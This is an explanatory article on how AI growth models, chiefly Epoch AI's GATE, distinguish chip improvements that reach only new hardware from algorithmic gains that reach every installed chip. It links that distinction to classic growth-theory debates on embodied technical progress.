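# Hardware upgrades and software advances in growth models of AI capital

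## Chips, algorithms and the capital stock

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes as people accumulate capital and improve technology. Capital here means durable goods used in production, such as machines and buildings. Some recent growth models treat the computer chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems as a separate kind of capital.

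Better chips give buyers more computing per dollar, and better algorithms get more useful work from a given amount of computing. A better chip design adds nothing until somebody buys the new chips, and it doesn't improve the ones already installed, whereas a better algorithm can run on every chip already in use. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI of how AI automation might change the world economy, includes this difference. It is harder to work out which of a model's results depend on the difference than to state it.

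### A data centre as a capital stock

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 1,000 AI chips. During the year its owner buys 300 more, and 100 of the original chips fail or are retired, so it has 1,200 at the end of the year. The number of chips at the start or end of the year is a stock, a quantity that exists at one moment, while the numbers bought and lost are flows, quantities per year. Investment is the spending that adds new capital to the stock. Physical depreciation is the share of installed capacity that the owner loses each year to failure and retirement, in this case 10 percent.

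Additions to the stock of AI chips and losses from it are both large. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and buyers installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. Because chips differ in speed, these figures measure computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one TPUv7, a Google chip, as about 2.3 H100s, based on the number of operations each performs. In its model documentation, Epoch AI puts losses at roughly 30 percent of the computing stock per year, an estimate drawn from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed.

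An asset becomes obsolete, in the sense used here, when better or cheaper substitutes lower its value even though it works as well as before. If Nvidia releases a chip that costs the same as the old one and runs twice as fast, the old chips in a data centre still compute as much as they did, but nobody will pay the old price for them. The OECD's manual *Measuring Capital* (2009), a guide for national statistical offices, gives the example of the electromechanical calculator, which lost value suddenly and sharply when electronic calculators appeared in the 1960s.

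The example reflects a more general point in the manual, that capital is both a store of wealth and a source of services in production. Obsolescence reduces the wealth, so it belongs in an estimate of what a data centre would sell for but not in an estimate of how much work it can do. The word "depreciation" can obscure this distinction because in national accounts it covers both physical wear and normal obsolescence. In practice, a loss of value can also lead to a loss of capacity, as when an owner switches off a working chip because its electricity costs more than its output is worth.

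### From dollars to useful work

Engineers measure a chip's output in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. An H100 performs about 10^15 of them per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 per year, and *GATE* puts its price at about $30,000. Dividing the yearly operations by the price gives the chip's hardware efficiency, H, which is 10^18 operations per year per dollar. H is somewhat lower for large installations, because their owners also pay for cooling, power delivery and fast connections between the chips. The compute stock, Q, is the total yearly capacity of all installed chips, regardless of when they were bought or what H was at the time.

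Raw operations do not say how much a developer can get done. Software efficiency, S, measures how much useful work one operation does relative to a base year. If S is 1 in 2025 and later reaches 2, each operation then does what two did in 2025. "Software" is a loose word for what goes into S: Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and better training techniques along with better algorithms, so long as they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

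C = Q × S

The formula makes doubling S exactly as valuable as doubling Q, so a developer should be indifferent between the two. This is a strong simplification. For instance, some algorithms help large models more than small ones, which a single number cannot show. But the simplification puts chips and algorithms on one scale, and most of the calculations that follow depend on it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how hardware turns dollars into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance. The cost of training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Over those four years, the number of operations a dollar bought doubled about every two years, a fourfold increase. The number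 of operations the task needed halved about every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold. Together, these trends imply a 160-fold fall in cost, which is close to the actual fall given how rough the figures are, and most of it came from algorithms.

The ImageNet figures concern training, one of the two main uses of effective compute. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. The other main use is inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training is a fixed cost, since any number of copies can use the same parameters at the same time, while inference is a recurring cost, since every answer takes computation. Both draw on the same stock of chips, so a developer who uses more of it to train the next model has less left to run the current one.

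Software progress helps with both. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years. No comparable figure could exist for hardware progress, because better chip designs do not change what a given set of chips can do.

### Ten new chips and a hundred old ones

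A firm owns 100 old chips, each of which does one unit of work per year with the present software. If it buys 10 new chips that perform the same as the old ones, it has 110 units of effective compute.

Now suppose each new chip performs twice as many operations as an old one for the same price. The 100 old chips still supply 100 units of compute and the 10 new ones supply 20, so the firm has 120. That is 9 percent more than the 110 units it would have had without the improvement.

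If the chips instead stay the same and a researcher finds an algorithm that doubles each chip's output, the 110 chips do two units each, and the firm has 220 units in total.

| | Firm buys no chips | Firm buys 10 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 100 | 110 |
| New chips twice as good | 100 | 120 |
| Algorithm doubles every chip's output | 200 | 220 |
| Both | 200 | 240 |

The difference is clearest in the column for a firm that buys nothing, which stays at 100 when chips improve but rises to 200 when the algorithm improves. A firm that kept 100 chips and replaced ten old ones each year would need ten years to get the full benefit of the better chip design.

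The asymmetry matters less the faster the firm buys chips. Doubling the quality of new chips raises effective compute by the share of the total that those chips would have made up without the improvement, which is 10 out of 110 in the example. If the firm bought 200 chips rather than 10, the better design would give it 500 units instead of 300, a gain of 67 percent. The algorithm would still give a gain of 100 percent. The world's stock of AI chips has lately grown more like that of the firm that buys 200. When a stock triples within a year, at least two-thirds of the chips in it at the end are new, so better designs spread through it quickly. They would spread far more slowly if purchases fell off.

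Economists call hardware progress embodied because it takes effect only through newly installed capital. It is also called investment-specific because, as Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) write in *Accounting for Growth*, "you must invest to realize the benefits from it". Disembodied progress raises the productivity of all capital, old and new, without new investment. The economist Robert Solow drew this distinction in 1960 and compared disembodied progress to a time-and-motion study, in which a factory reorganises its work around the machines it already has.

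Disembodied progress can cost money, since researchers must be paid to look for better algorithms. In *GATE*, both chip design and algorithms improve only through spending on research. Once discovered, a better chip, unlike a better algorithm, requires further spending from everyone who wants to use it.

Similarly, in the ImageNet case, a laboratory that still used its 2017 chips in 2021 would have had the 40-fold gain from algorithms, provided the new algorithms ran on those chips, but not the 4-fold gain from hardware.

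### What economists and forecasters want from the distinction

Hardware and software progress affect a data centre owner's incentives to invest differently. The prospect of better chips next year gives the owner a reason to wait, and it lowers the price this year's chips will fetch later. A better algorithm would work on both years' chips, so the prospect of one gives no reason to prefer next year's. The economist Ben Golub, in a review of the model that Epoch AI published, called this asymmetry "of central importance to the macroeconomic dynamics of investment". Who gains also matters, because the firm that improves the algorithm often doesn't own the chips. Epoch AI notes that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies.

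For someone forecasting AI progress, the main concern is how long each kind of improvement takes to have an effect. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a delay of about three months for software improvements, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and less for changes that developers make after training. A better chip design takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then produce a stock of chips. New factories take years. If AI systems come to do most of the research, progress in algorithms could therefore speed up well before anyone installs newly designed chips.

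The effects of hardware upgrades and software advances can't be worked out from chips and algorithms alone, because purchases respond to progress and progress responds to spending. Growth models include both responses. The modeller writes down the stocks, a rule for how each one changes, and an assumption about how people choose between consuming now and investing for later, then works out the path that follows. The results depend on these choices. Epoch AI says that its own model's output does not represent its forecasts, and it trusts the model more for the general shape of events than for numbers. Such models are still useful for studying why it matters that software advances can improve existing chips as well as new ones. A modeller can let algorithms improve only the new chips, leave every other equation alone, and see which results change.

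## How effective compute accumulates in the GATE model

Epoch AI released *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that investment and technical progress are calculated within the model instead of being assumed. The model centres on a feedback loop in which spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which lets AI systems take over more of the tasks that people now do. This raises the world's output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

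A model trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The compute left for inference runs the trained models as "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. By default, Epoch AI assumes that AI could do every task once training reached about 10^36.5 effective operations, nearly eleven orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start of 2025.

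GATE assumes a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also splits compute between training and inference. All these choices aim to give a typical household the best possible lifetime of consumption. No real economy has such a planner, but Golub points out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same outcome, except that firms do not capture all the benefits of their research.

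At the default settings, the loop runs so fast that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, a result that Epoch AI, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, considers extremely unlikely to prove correct. The equations for chips and algorithms can still be studied separately, because they do not depend on the planner's choices. They convert any path of spending, sensible or not, into a path of effective compute.

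### From spending to effective compute

The compute stock, Q, rises when people buy chips and falls when chips fail or their owners retire them:

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

Here dQ/dt is the stock's rate of change, and I is yearly spending on new chips, excluding the extra costs of expanding quickly. H is hardware efficiency and δ is physical depreciation. Epoch AI starts the simulation with spending of $200 billion a year and H at 10^18. If expansion had no extra costs, a year's purchases at those values would add capacity for 2 × 10^29 operations per year.

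H multiplies only I in this equation, so a later change in H does not affect the chips already counted in Q.

Effective compute is C = Q × S, and both Q and S change over time. One way to see what happens to C is to draw a rectangle with sides Q and S, so that its area is C. If Q grows a little, the rectangle gains a thin strip of length S, and if S grows a little, it gains another of length Q. (Where the strips meet there is also a tiny corner, which vanishes as the time step shrinks.) This is the product rule of calculus:

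dC/dt = S × dQ/dt + Q × dS/dt

Putting in the equation for dQ/dt gives

dC/dt = S × (I × H − δ × Q) + Q × dS/dt

Since Q × S is C, and Q is C divided by S, this becomes the model's law of motion for effective compute:

dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δ × C + I × H × S

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C × (dS/dt)/S | Better algorithms raise the output of the whole stock, at the growth rate of S |
| − δ × C | Failed and retired chips take their effective compute with them |
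| I × H × S | New chips add capacity at today's hardware efficiency and run today's software |

Suppose a stock provides 100 units of effective compute with S equal to 1. The stock loses 30 percent of its capacity a year, purchases add 60 units a year, and S is growing at 70 percent a year. Effective compute is then rising at a rate of 70 − 30 + 60 = 100 units a year. Growth in H doesn't affect this current rate, but it increases how much capacity the same spending buys later. If H grows at 27.5 percent a year, then after one year, the same spending would add 76.5 units of raw capacity a year instead of 60.

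The asymmetry between hardware and software therefore comes entirely from the software term, C × (dS/dt)/S, which has no hardware counterpart, C × (dH/dt)/H. Without the software term, H and S would appear only as the product H × S, so better chips and better algorithms would be indistinguishable in the model. This would mean that each chip kept its original software for life.

For a buyer of new capacity, H and S are interchangeable even in the full model. A unit of new effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, so doubling either one halves the price. H and S differ only in how they affect chips that people already own.

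Because chips give off heat, Epoch AI caps the computing that the world can use at 2 × 10^38 operations per year, a figure based on 1 percent of the energy that the Earth gives off annually. The cap is about two billion times the rough estimate of 10^29 that the model's documentation cites for the existing stock, and C = Q × S is accurate until the stock gets much closer to the cap. Near the cap, more or better chips would add very little effective compute, but doubling S would still double it.

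### How research raises H and S

Hardware and software efficiency both respond to research spending by the same rule:

(dE/dt)/E = θ × R^λ / E^φ

E stands for either H or S, so the left-hand side is the growth rate g_H or g_S. R is yearly spending on research to improve E. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and because some extra spending goes into higher prices. The exponent φ is positive because ideas become harder to find as E rises, so the same spending produces slower growth. The constant θ is set so that initial growth matches current estimates.

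Epoch AI uses these default values:

| | Hardware efficiency (H) | Software efficiency (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 10^18 operations per year per dollar | 1 |
| Growth at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Returns to research, λ/φ | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling | 10^23 | 10^4 |
| Plausible range for the ceiling | 10^21 to 10^25 | 10^2 to 10^12 |

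With λ at 0.14, ten times as much research spending makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The ratio λ/φ determines how fast efficiency can grow in the longer run as research spending grows. If spending grows by 1 percent a year, hardware efficiency can keep growing by 5.2 percent a year and software efficiency by 1.25 percent, as long as both are far from their ceilings. Hardware research therefore runs into diminishing returns much more slowly, even though software efficiency grows faster at the start.

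Some of these numbers rest on little evidence. Epoch AI took the value of λ from research on Stockfish, a chess program, because the best data were available there, and uses the same value for chip design. Software returns range from 0.5 to 3 across different kinds of software, and the model uses 1.25. The $5 billion for software research assumes 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each and leaves out the computing for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, thought that experiments took more computing than either training or useful inference.

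Epoch AI's doubling times for the two starting growth rates match different compounding assumptions. It says hardware (H), growing at 27.5 percent a year, doubles about every 2.5 years, which is right if growth compounds continuously. It says software (S), growing at 70 percent a year, doubles about every 16 months, which is right only if growth compounds once a year. The equations imply continuous compounding, which would make S double in about 12 months. If both compounded yearly instead, H would take nearly three years to double. Estimates for particular benchmarks put software doubling times at 8 to 16 months, and Epoch AI leans towards the slow end because it expects progress towards automating every task to be slower than progress on a narrow test.

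The research rule has the same form for hardware and software, and so does an optional setting that lowers the returns to research to reflect the benefits that firms fail to capture. Neither creates the asymmetry between hardware and software. At the default values, doubling software research would cost an extra $5 billion a year and raise g_S from 70 percent to about 77 percent, while doubling hardware research would cost an extra $100 billion and raise g_H from 27.5 percent to about 30 percent. Software research appears to give more growth per dollar, but these figures would be the same in a model where better algorithms reached only new chips.

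#### The ceilings

Neither chips nor algorithms can improve forever, so the model multiplies each growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches its maximum:

Λ = (log E_max − log E) / (log E_max − log E_0)

E_0 is the starting value and E_max is the ceiling. The factor is the share of the distance between them that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. Software starts four orders of magnitude below its ceiling, so when S reaches 100, it has covered half the distance and grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling. Suppose research spending rises just enough to keep growth at 70 percent a year before the factor is applied. S would then take about nine years to reach 100, instead of the six and a half it would take without a ceiling.

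Golub asked how much the model's conclusions would change if its exponential trends were the early parts of curves that level off. The model's ceilings already include one form of levelling off, but how soon it begins depends on values that are poorly known.

Epoch AI calls its software ceiling highly speculative. It considers three rough arguments:

- A theoretical result about the smallest network that can fit a set of data suggests that developers could have trained a leading image classifier with about ten orders of magnitude less computation.
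- A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of life. If the first AI able to do every task needs 10^36, there would be room for about twelve orders of magnitude.
- Algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and another four seem more likely than not.

The default ceiling of 10^4 follows the trend and is by far the lowest of these figures. With a ceiling of 10^12, software at S = 100 would progress at 83 percent of its unconstrained speed instead of 50 percent.

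The hardware ceiling comes from the energy that present chip technology needs for each operation. Epoch AI estimates that a joule could at best power about 5 × 10^15 operations. If electricity cost one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would then buy roughly 10^24 operations, or 10^23 a year for ten years. That calculation uses 4-bit numbers, a very low precision. For 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's estimate of the limit is more than ten times lower, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^22. This is still within the range Epoch AI considers plausible.

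With the default ceilings, better algorithms alone cannot automate the economy. They can supply at most four of the nearly eleven orders of magnitude between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and one sufficient for every task. Running models for longer when they answer can make up for about two and a half more. The remaining orders of magnitude, just over four, have to come from more physical operations, through better chips, more chips or longer use of them.

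Greenblatt found it unclear how the model handled falling returns near the limits of software, or AI systems that become better at research as developers train them with more compute. He thought the model's assumptions on these points amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. The ceiling factor accounts for falling returns, though crudely. The equations barely account for AI researchers, because R is a sum of money. Even brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only by making the world richer and leaving more to spend on research.

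### Doubling S and doubling H

A single sudden improvement shows the effect of the law of motion more clearly than steady progress does. In this example, a stock of 100 units, with S equal to 1, loses 30 percent a year. Its owners spend a constant amount that buys 30 units a year, which replaces the losses and keeps the stock at 100.

If an algorithm doubles S, effective compute goes from 100 to 200 at once and stays there.

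If a new design doubles H instead, effective compute on that day is still 100. The same spending now buys 60 units a year, which is more than the 30 that the owners lose, and the stock starts to grow. As it grows, so do the losses. It levels off at 200, where a 30 percent loss equals the 60 units of purchases. Along the way, t years after the improvement,

Q = 200 − 100 × e^(−0.3t)

| Years after the improvement | S doubles | H doubles |
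|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 126 |
| 2 | 200 | 145 |
| 5 | 200 | 178 |
| 10 | 200 | 195 |

The gap to 200 halves every 2.3 years. Over time, it totals about 333 unit-years of effective compute, or more than three years' work by the original stock. The owners never recover that work, even though both improvements eventually lead to the same level.

In a stock of constant size, owners can add better chips only as fast as they lose old ones, so longer-lasting chips slow the spread of a new design. If owners lost only 10 percent of their old chips a year, the gap between the stock's average performance and the new design's would take almost seven years to halve.

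The example leaves out the extra cost of expanding quickly. In the full model this cost depends on how fast capacity grows, and a better chip makes capacity grow faster for the same money. The gain from doubling H would therefore arrive more slowly than the table shows. Doubling S doesn't incur this cost because it requires no installation.

### When spending is growing

The world's stock of AI chips is not constant, and growth changes the comparison a great deal. Let X be the stock after a doubling of H, divided by what the stock would have been without it if spending had been the same. X starts at 1 and heads for 2. Let a be yearly purchases as a share of the stock in the case without the improvement. The law of motion for Q then gives

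dX/dt = a × (2 − X)

The remaining gap, 2 − X, closes at the rate a. Purchases of a given size relative to the stock have the same effect whether they replace old chips or add to their number.

If spending grows steadily at a rate g, the stock without the improvement grows at g as well. Purchases have to cover both this growth and the losses, so a = g + δ and

X = 2 − e^(−(g + δ)t)

Setting g = 0 gives the constant-stock example. With g = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the gap closes at a rate of 1.1 and halves in about 0.6 years. The rates compound continuously, so g = 0.9 means that spending multiplies by about 2.5 every year. The stock then grows by the same factor, somewhat less than the world's stock grew in 2025, when it tripled.

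| Growth of spending (g) | Physical depreciation (δ) | Gain one year after H doubles | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 0 | 0.3 | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 45% | 1.2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.6 years |

Doubling S immediately gives a 100 percent gain in every row. The asymmetry is therefore large when the stock is static and small when it grows fast. In the row where spending falls by about 10 percent a year, owners don't replace all the chips they lose, and a better design takes three and a half years to deliver half its benefit.

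Real progress comes as a stream of improvements, not one doubling. Suppose that H and S grow steadily at the default starting rates, far from their ceilings, with both rates compounding continuously. Purchases now grow in capacity as well as in dollars, so their share of the stock settles at g + g_H + δ, and effective compute settles at

C = I × H × S / (g + g_H + δ)

This lets us vary which chips each kind of progress improves while holding everything else fixed. If better algorithms worked only on new chips, old chips would fall behind in software too, and the denominator would be g + g_H + g_S + δ. If better chip designs also improved chips already installed, g_H would drop out, leaving g + δ. The table compares these cases for the same spending path, with effective compute in the actual model set to 100 in each column.

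| | Constant spending, δ = 0.3 | Spending growing at 0.9, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve only new chips | 45 | 66 |
| Algorithms improve all chips, designs only new ones (the actual model) | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms and designs both improve all chips | 192 | 125 |

Within each column, effective compute grows at the same long-run rate in all three cases. The reach of an improvement changes only the level of effective compute at a given date, and a lower level is equivalent to a delay. With constant spending, a version of the model in which algorithms improved only new chips would reach each level of effective compute about ten months later than the actual model does. With spending growing at 0.9, that version would have a third less effective compute at any moment, but it would be less than three months behind because effective compute grows so quickly.

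## What growth theory already knew about embodied progress

Since 1960, economists have had a model in which progress reaches only new machines, and by 1962 they had one that combined it with progress that reaches all machines. In the review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub wrote of the asymmetry between hardware and software in GATE, "To my knowledge, this has not been done before". The earlier models make this wrong if taken broadly, but Golub was discussing economic treatments of AI, where the claim is much easier to defend. The economists of the 1960s also asked which results depend on whether progress reaches all machines or only new ones, and several of their answers carry over to AI chips.

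### Adding up machines of different ages

In 1957, Robert Solow estimated that US output per hour of work had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that growth in capital explained only an eighth of the increase. He attributed the rest to technical change in a broad sense. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow recalled that this result had seemed contrary to common sense, because it meant that extra investment would do little for growth, even temporarily. His 1957 model assumed that technical progress applied to old and new machines alike. If most innovations required new equipment, investment would also bring new technology into use, and the model would understate the value of investment.

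To put this into a model, Solow needed a way to measure a stock of unlike machines. Suppose that a dollar buys q units of productive capacity and that q rises as designs improve. A vintage is the set of all machines bought in the same year. Let K_v be the capacity that survives from vintage v, which is spending in that year times q in that year, minus physical depreciation since. With L_v workers, the vintage produces

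Y_v = K_v^α × L_v^(1−α)

This is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which capital always earns the share α of income.

Employers move workers between vintages until one more worker would add the same output anywhere. What one more worker adds depends only on K_v/L_v, so every vintage ends up with the same capacity per worker. That common ratio is K/L, where K is the sum of all the K_v and L is the whole workforce. Each vintage then produces K_v × (L/K)^(1−α), and adding them up gives

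Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Ages no longer appear in the formula. For example, a firm with 100 old machines of one unit each and 50 new machines of two units each has 200 units of capacity. With 40 workers, it assigns 20 to the old machines and 20 to the new ones, and it produces as much as it would with 200 old machines and the same 40 workers. Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro (1999) use essentially this argument to build their capital stock in *The importance of the embodied question revisited*.

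K changes over time by the same rule as GATE's compute stock, with q in place of H:

dK/dt = I × q − δ × K

In Greenwood and Jovanovic's account of Solow's model, disembodied progress is a factor z that multiplies all output: Y = z × K^α × L^(1−α). If z equals S^α, this becomes (S × K)^α × L^(1−α), where S multiplies K as it does in effective compute.

For the adding up to work exactly, Greenwood and Jovanovic require that doubling a plant's capital and labour doubles its output, that plants differ only in their machines, and that old plants never close even as their machines wear out. Harper (2003), in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, gives an everyday example of it failing, in which one fast computer is not a perfect substitute for two slow ones with the same total cost because two people can use the slow ones at once. GATE avoids the general problem by measuring all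 chips in operations per year, which assumes that an operation is equally useful on any chip.

Golub also praised GATE for making investment in both technologies endogenous, but this has precedents too. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a 1998 model by Per Krusell in which makers of capital goods hire labour to improve their products. In the 1999 model by Boucekkine and colleagues, embodied and disembodied progress both respond to investment. GATE is new in applying this idea to computing.

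### Does the mix matter in the long run?

Phelps (1962), in *The New View of Investment*, examined how investment affects productivity in the short and long run when progress is embodied. Boucekkine and colleagues summarise his result as showing that embodied progress speeds up the approach to the long-run path, but growth on that path depends only on the total rate of progress. The main assumption is that z and q grow at constant rates, g_z and g_q, which nothing in the economy can change.

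The result takes only a few lines to derive if the workforce is constant, production is Cobb-Douglas, and people invest a constant share of output. On a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at a constant rate, the capital stock has to grow as fast as purchases of new capacity. These grow at the rate of output, g_Y, plus g_q, because each dollar buys more every year. Output in turn grows at g_z plus α times the growth rate of capital, which is g_Y + g_q. Solving for g_Y gives

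g_Y = (g_z + α × g_q) / (1 − α)

Only the sum g_z + α × g_q matters. One percentage point of growth in q counts as much as α percentage points of growth in z, because q improves only the capital that goes into production.

By contrast, the speed of adjustment depends directly on g_q. If people start to invest a larger share of output, the economy moves towards a higher path, and near that path the remaining gap closes at the rate (1 − α) × (g_Y + g_q + δ). The table compares two economies with the same total progress, an α of 0.3 and physical depreciation of 10 percent a year.

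| | All progress disembodied | All progress embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of z | 1.4% | 0 |
| Growth of q | 0 | 4.7% |
| Long-run growth of output | 2% | 2% |
| Time for half the gap to close | 8.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Long-run gain in output from investing a tenth more | 4.2% | 4.2% |

*Reply* (1964), which answers the economist R. C. O. Matthews's comments on Phelps's article, reports the same pattern. When progress is embodied, the economy normally moves faster between long-run paths and earns a higher return to saving, but a change in the saving ratio has the same long-run effect on output whether or not progress is embodied. Likewise, for a given path of spending, the altered versions of GATE's law of motion all had the same long-run growth rate.

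Even if long-run growth is the same, the transition can take decades. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that the first diesel locomotive appeared in the United States in 1925, but diesels did not make up half of the locomotives in use until about 1951. They also cite the historian Paul David's work on the slow spread of electricity through American factories in the early 1900s. Older plants that ran on water and steam were durable, so their owners had little reason to replace them. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and fabricated metals, tended to adopt electricity first. This is consistent with the arithmetic for chips, where a better design spreads faster when purchases are large relative to the existing stock.

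Phelps's result no longer holds if the rate of progress depends on investment. Boucekkine and colleagues assume learning by doing, in which producers improve as the economy accumulates capital. Let m measure how strongly this learning improves new machines. Since the model fixes the total effect of learning, a higher m means that learning does less to raise the productivity of machines of every age. Output per person then grows at

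g_Y = R / (σ + m / (1 − m))

R is the return on investment minus both physical depreciation and an allowance for people's impatience. σ measures how unwilling people are to accept less consumption now for more later.

A higher m lowers growth. When progress is embodied, better machines make existing ones obsolete, and investors have to count this loss of value as part of the user cost, the yearly cost of holding a unit of capital. Higher user costs discourage investment, which reduces learning. Boucekkine and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why US growth slowed after 1973. In their calibration, the embodied share of progress rises from 52 percent before that year to 86 percent after it, and growth in the formula falls by about 30 percent. They chose their parameter values to match the slowdown, so the match is not independent evidence for the mechanism.

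Also, growth in the model settles at a constant rate only if the two learning effects together exactly offset the diminishing returns to capital. If learning were slightly weaker, growth would die away, and if it were slightly stronger, growth would become explosive, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. In 2026, economists studying AI returned to Phelps's question, one version of which is whether the embodied share affects where this threshold lies.

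### Can data tell the two apart?

Solow expected the model with embodied progress to fit the historical data better than his earlier one, but it did not, and he told his Nobel audience that this was "at least a puzzle". Edward Denison, who spent years measuring the sources of US growth, concluded that embodiment had no explanatory value. In a 1964 article that Greenwood and Jovanovic quote, Denison called the question "of little importance for policy in the United States", because making the average machine a year newer would hardly affect output.

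A rough calculation shows why. If new equipment improves by 4 percent a year and equipment earns 17 percent of income, making the stock one year newer raises output by about 0.7 percent, and only once. Chips improve by about 30 percent a year, rather than 4, if hardware efficiency grows at GATE's starting rate. Denison could therefore have been right about American machinery even if his conclusion does not hold for data centres.

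Greenwood and Jovanovic argue that Denison missed the point because models of embodied progress differ in their policy implications. In one model they discuss, makers of capital goods learn from each other's experience, so a subsidy to those industries makes people better off. In another, firms receive the full benefit of what they learn, and a policy that promotes growth makes people worse off.

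Jorgenson (1966), in *The Embodiment Hypothesis*, raised a more basic difficulty. As Harper explains, Jorgenson observed that Solow's two models are indistinguishable if everything grows exponentially. One way to see the problem is to write down how much capacity a dollar spent in year v still provides in year t:

e^(g_q × v) × e^(−δ × (t − v)) = e^(g_q × t) × e^(−(δ + g_q) × (t − v))

On the left, each new vintage is better than the last, and machines wear out at the rate δ. On the right, all machines improve every year regardless of age, but they wear out faster, at the rate δ + g_q. Both sides give the same capacity for every vintage at every date, so data on investment and output fit both equally well. Harper traces the general point to the economist Robert Hall. A machine's age is the current date minus its vintage, so only two of the three can vary independently.

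For the chips in GATE, the right-hand side would mean that every chip gained 27.5 percent a year from better hardware while the stock lost 57.5 percent a year instead of 30. An engineer could reject this because a working chip from 2022 performs the same number of operations as it did when it was new. The engineer could also run a new algorithm on the old chip and see how much more useful work it does. Economists could not run such checks on a whole country's machinery, which is one reason the dispute lasted so long.

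Prices offer another way to separate the two. Suppose a manufacturer sells a new model for $1,500 alongside last year's model for $1,000, both unused. Neither the date nor the machines' age can explain the price gap, so statisticians conclude that the new model is 1.5 times as much capital. Harper describes this as standard practice at US statistical agencies for computers and some other high-tech equipment.

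Harper thinks the method may exaggerate progress. Buyers pay for everything they expect a machine to earn over its life, and an older model is likely to become unprofitable sooner. If last year's model does two-thirds as much work as the new one but will be worth running for fewer years, it might sell for only $750, half the new one's price. Statisticians would then count the new model as twice as much capital, although it does only 1.5 times as much work. The method therefore meets Jorgenson's objection only if prices reflect the work machines do now, which obsolescence can prevent.

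Some economists have looked for embodied progress in productivity figures instead. Whelan's *Embodiment, Productivity, and the Age Distribution of Capital* explains a test that goes back to Richard Nelson in 1964. If capital statistics overlook improvements in new machines, measured productivity should grow more slowly when the average machine is getting older. But Whelan found that productivity grew faster as the capital stock aged.

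A comparison between countries was more favourable to Solow's idea. He cited Edward Wolff's work on seven large economies between 1880 and 1979, in which the countries that invested fastest also had the fastest technical progress. Embodiment would produce this pattern if all seven could draw on the same innovations. Solow liked that interpretation but warned that causation might run the other way, since rapid progress also makes investment more profitable.

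### Measuring progress from equipment prices

The best-known estimate of embodied progress uses prices. In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell concluded that embodied progress accounted for most of postwar US growth. Boucekkine and colleagues report the 1997 estimate as about 60 percent of productivity growth.

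The method starts with the price of new equipment, adjusted for quality and divided by the price of consumer goods. If markets are competitive, this relative price p equals 1/q, so q has doubled if p has halved. Knowing q and spending on equipment, an economist can build up the equipment stock year by year from Solow's equation. The next step is a production function in which equipment earns 17 percent of income, structures such as buildings earn 13 percent, and labour earns the other 70. Any growth in output that these three inputs cannot explain counts as growth in z. On a balanced growth path with only equipment improving through q, output per hour grows at

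g_Y = (g_z + 0.17 × g_q) / 0.70

Boucekkine and colleagues use the 1997 article's figure of 3.2 percent a year for the growth of q. At that rate, embodied progress contributes about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the exercise with q growing at 4 percent and z at 0.38 percent, and attributed 63 percent of growth to embodied progress and 35 percent to disembodied progress.

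Dividing by 0.70 credits technical progress with the extra capital that people can afford as output rises. Solow's 1957 method counted growth in capital separately, so the percentages from the two methods measure different things.

In *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* (1992), Charles Hulten had estimated a much lower share, attributing at most 20 percent of productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1949 and 1983 to embodied change. His figure is not directly comparable with the 1997 article's 60 percent, because he studied one sector, excluded growth in the quantity of inputs from the total to be explained, and measured output differently. He counted investment goods in quality-adjusted units, whereas the 1997 article counted them by the consumption that people gave up to buy them.

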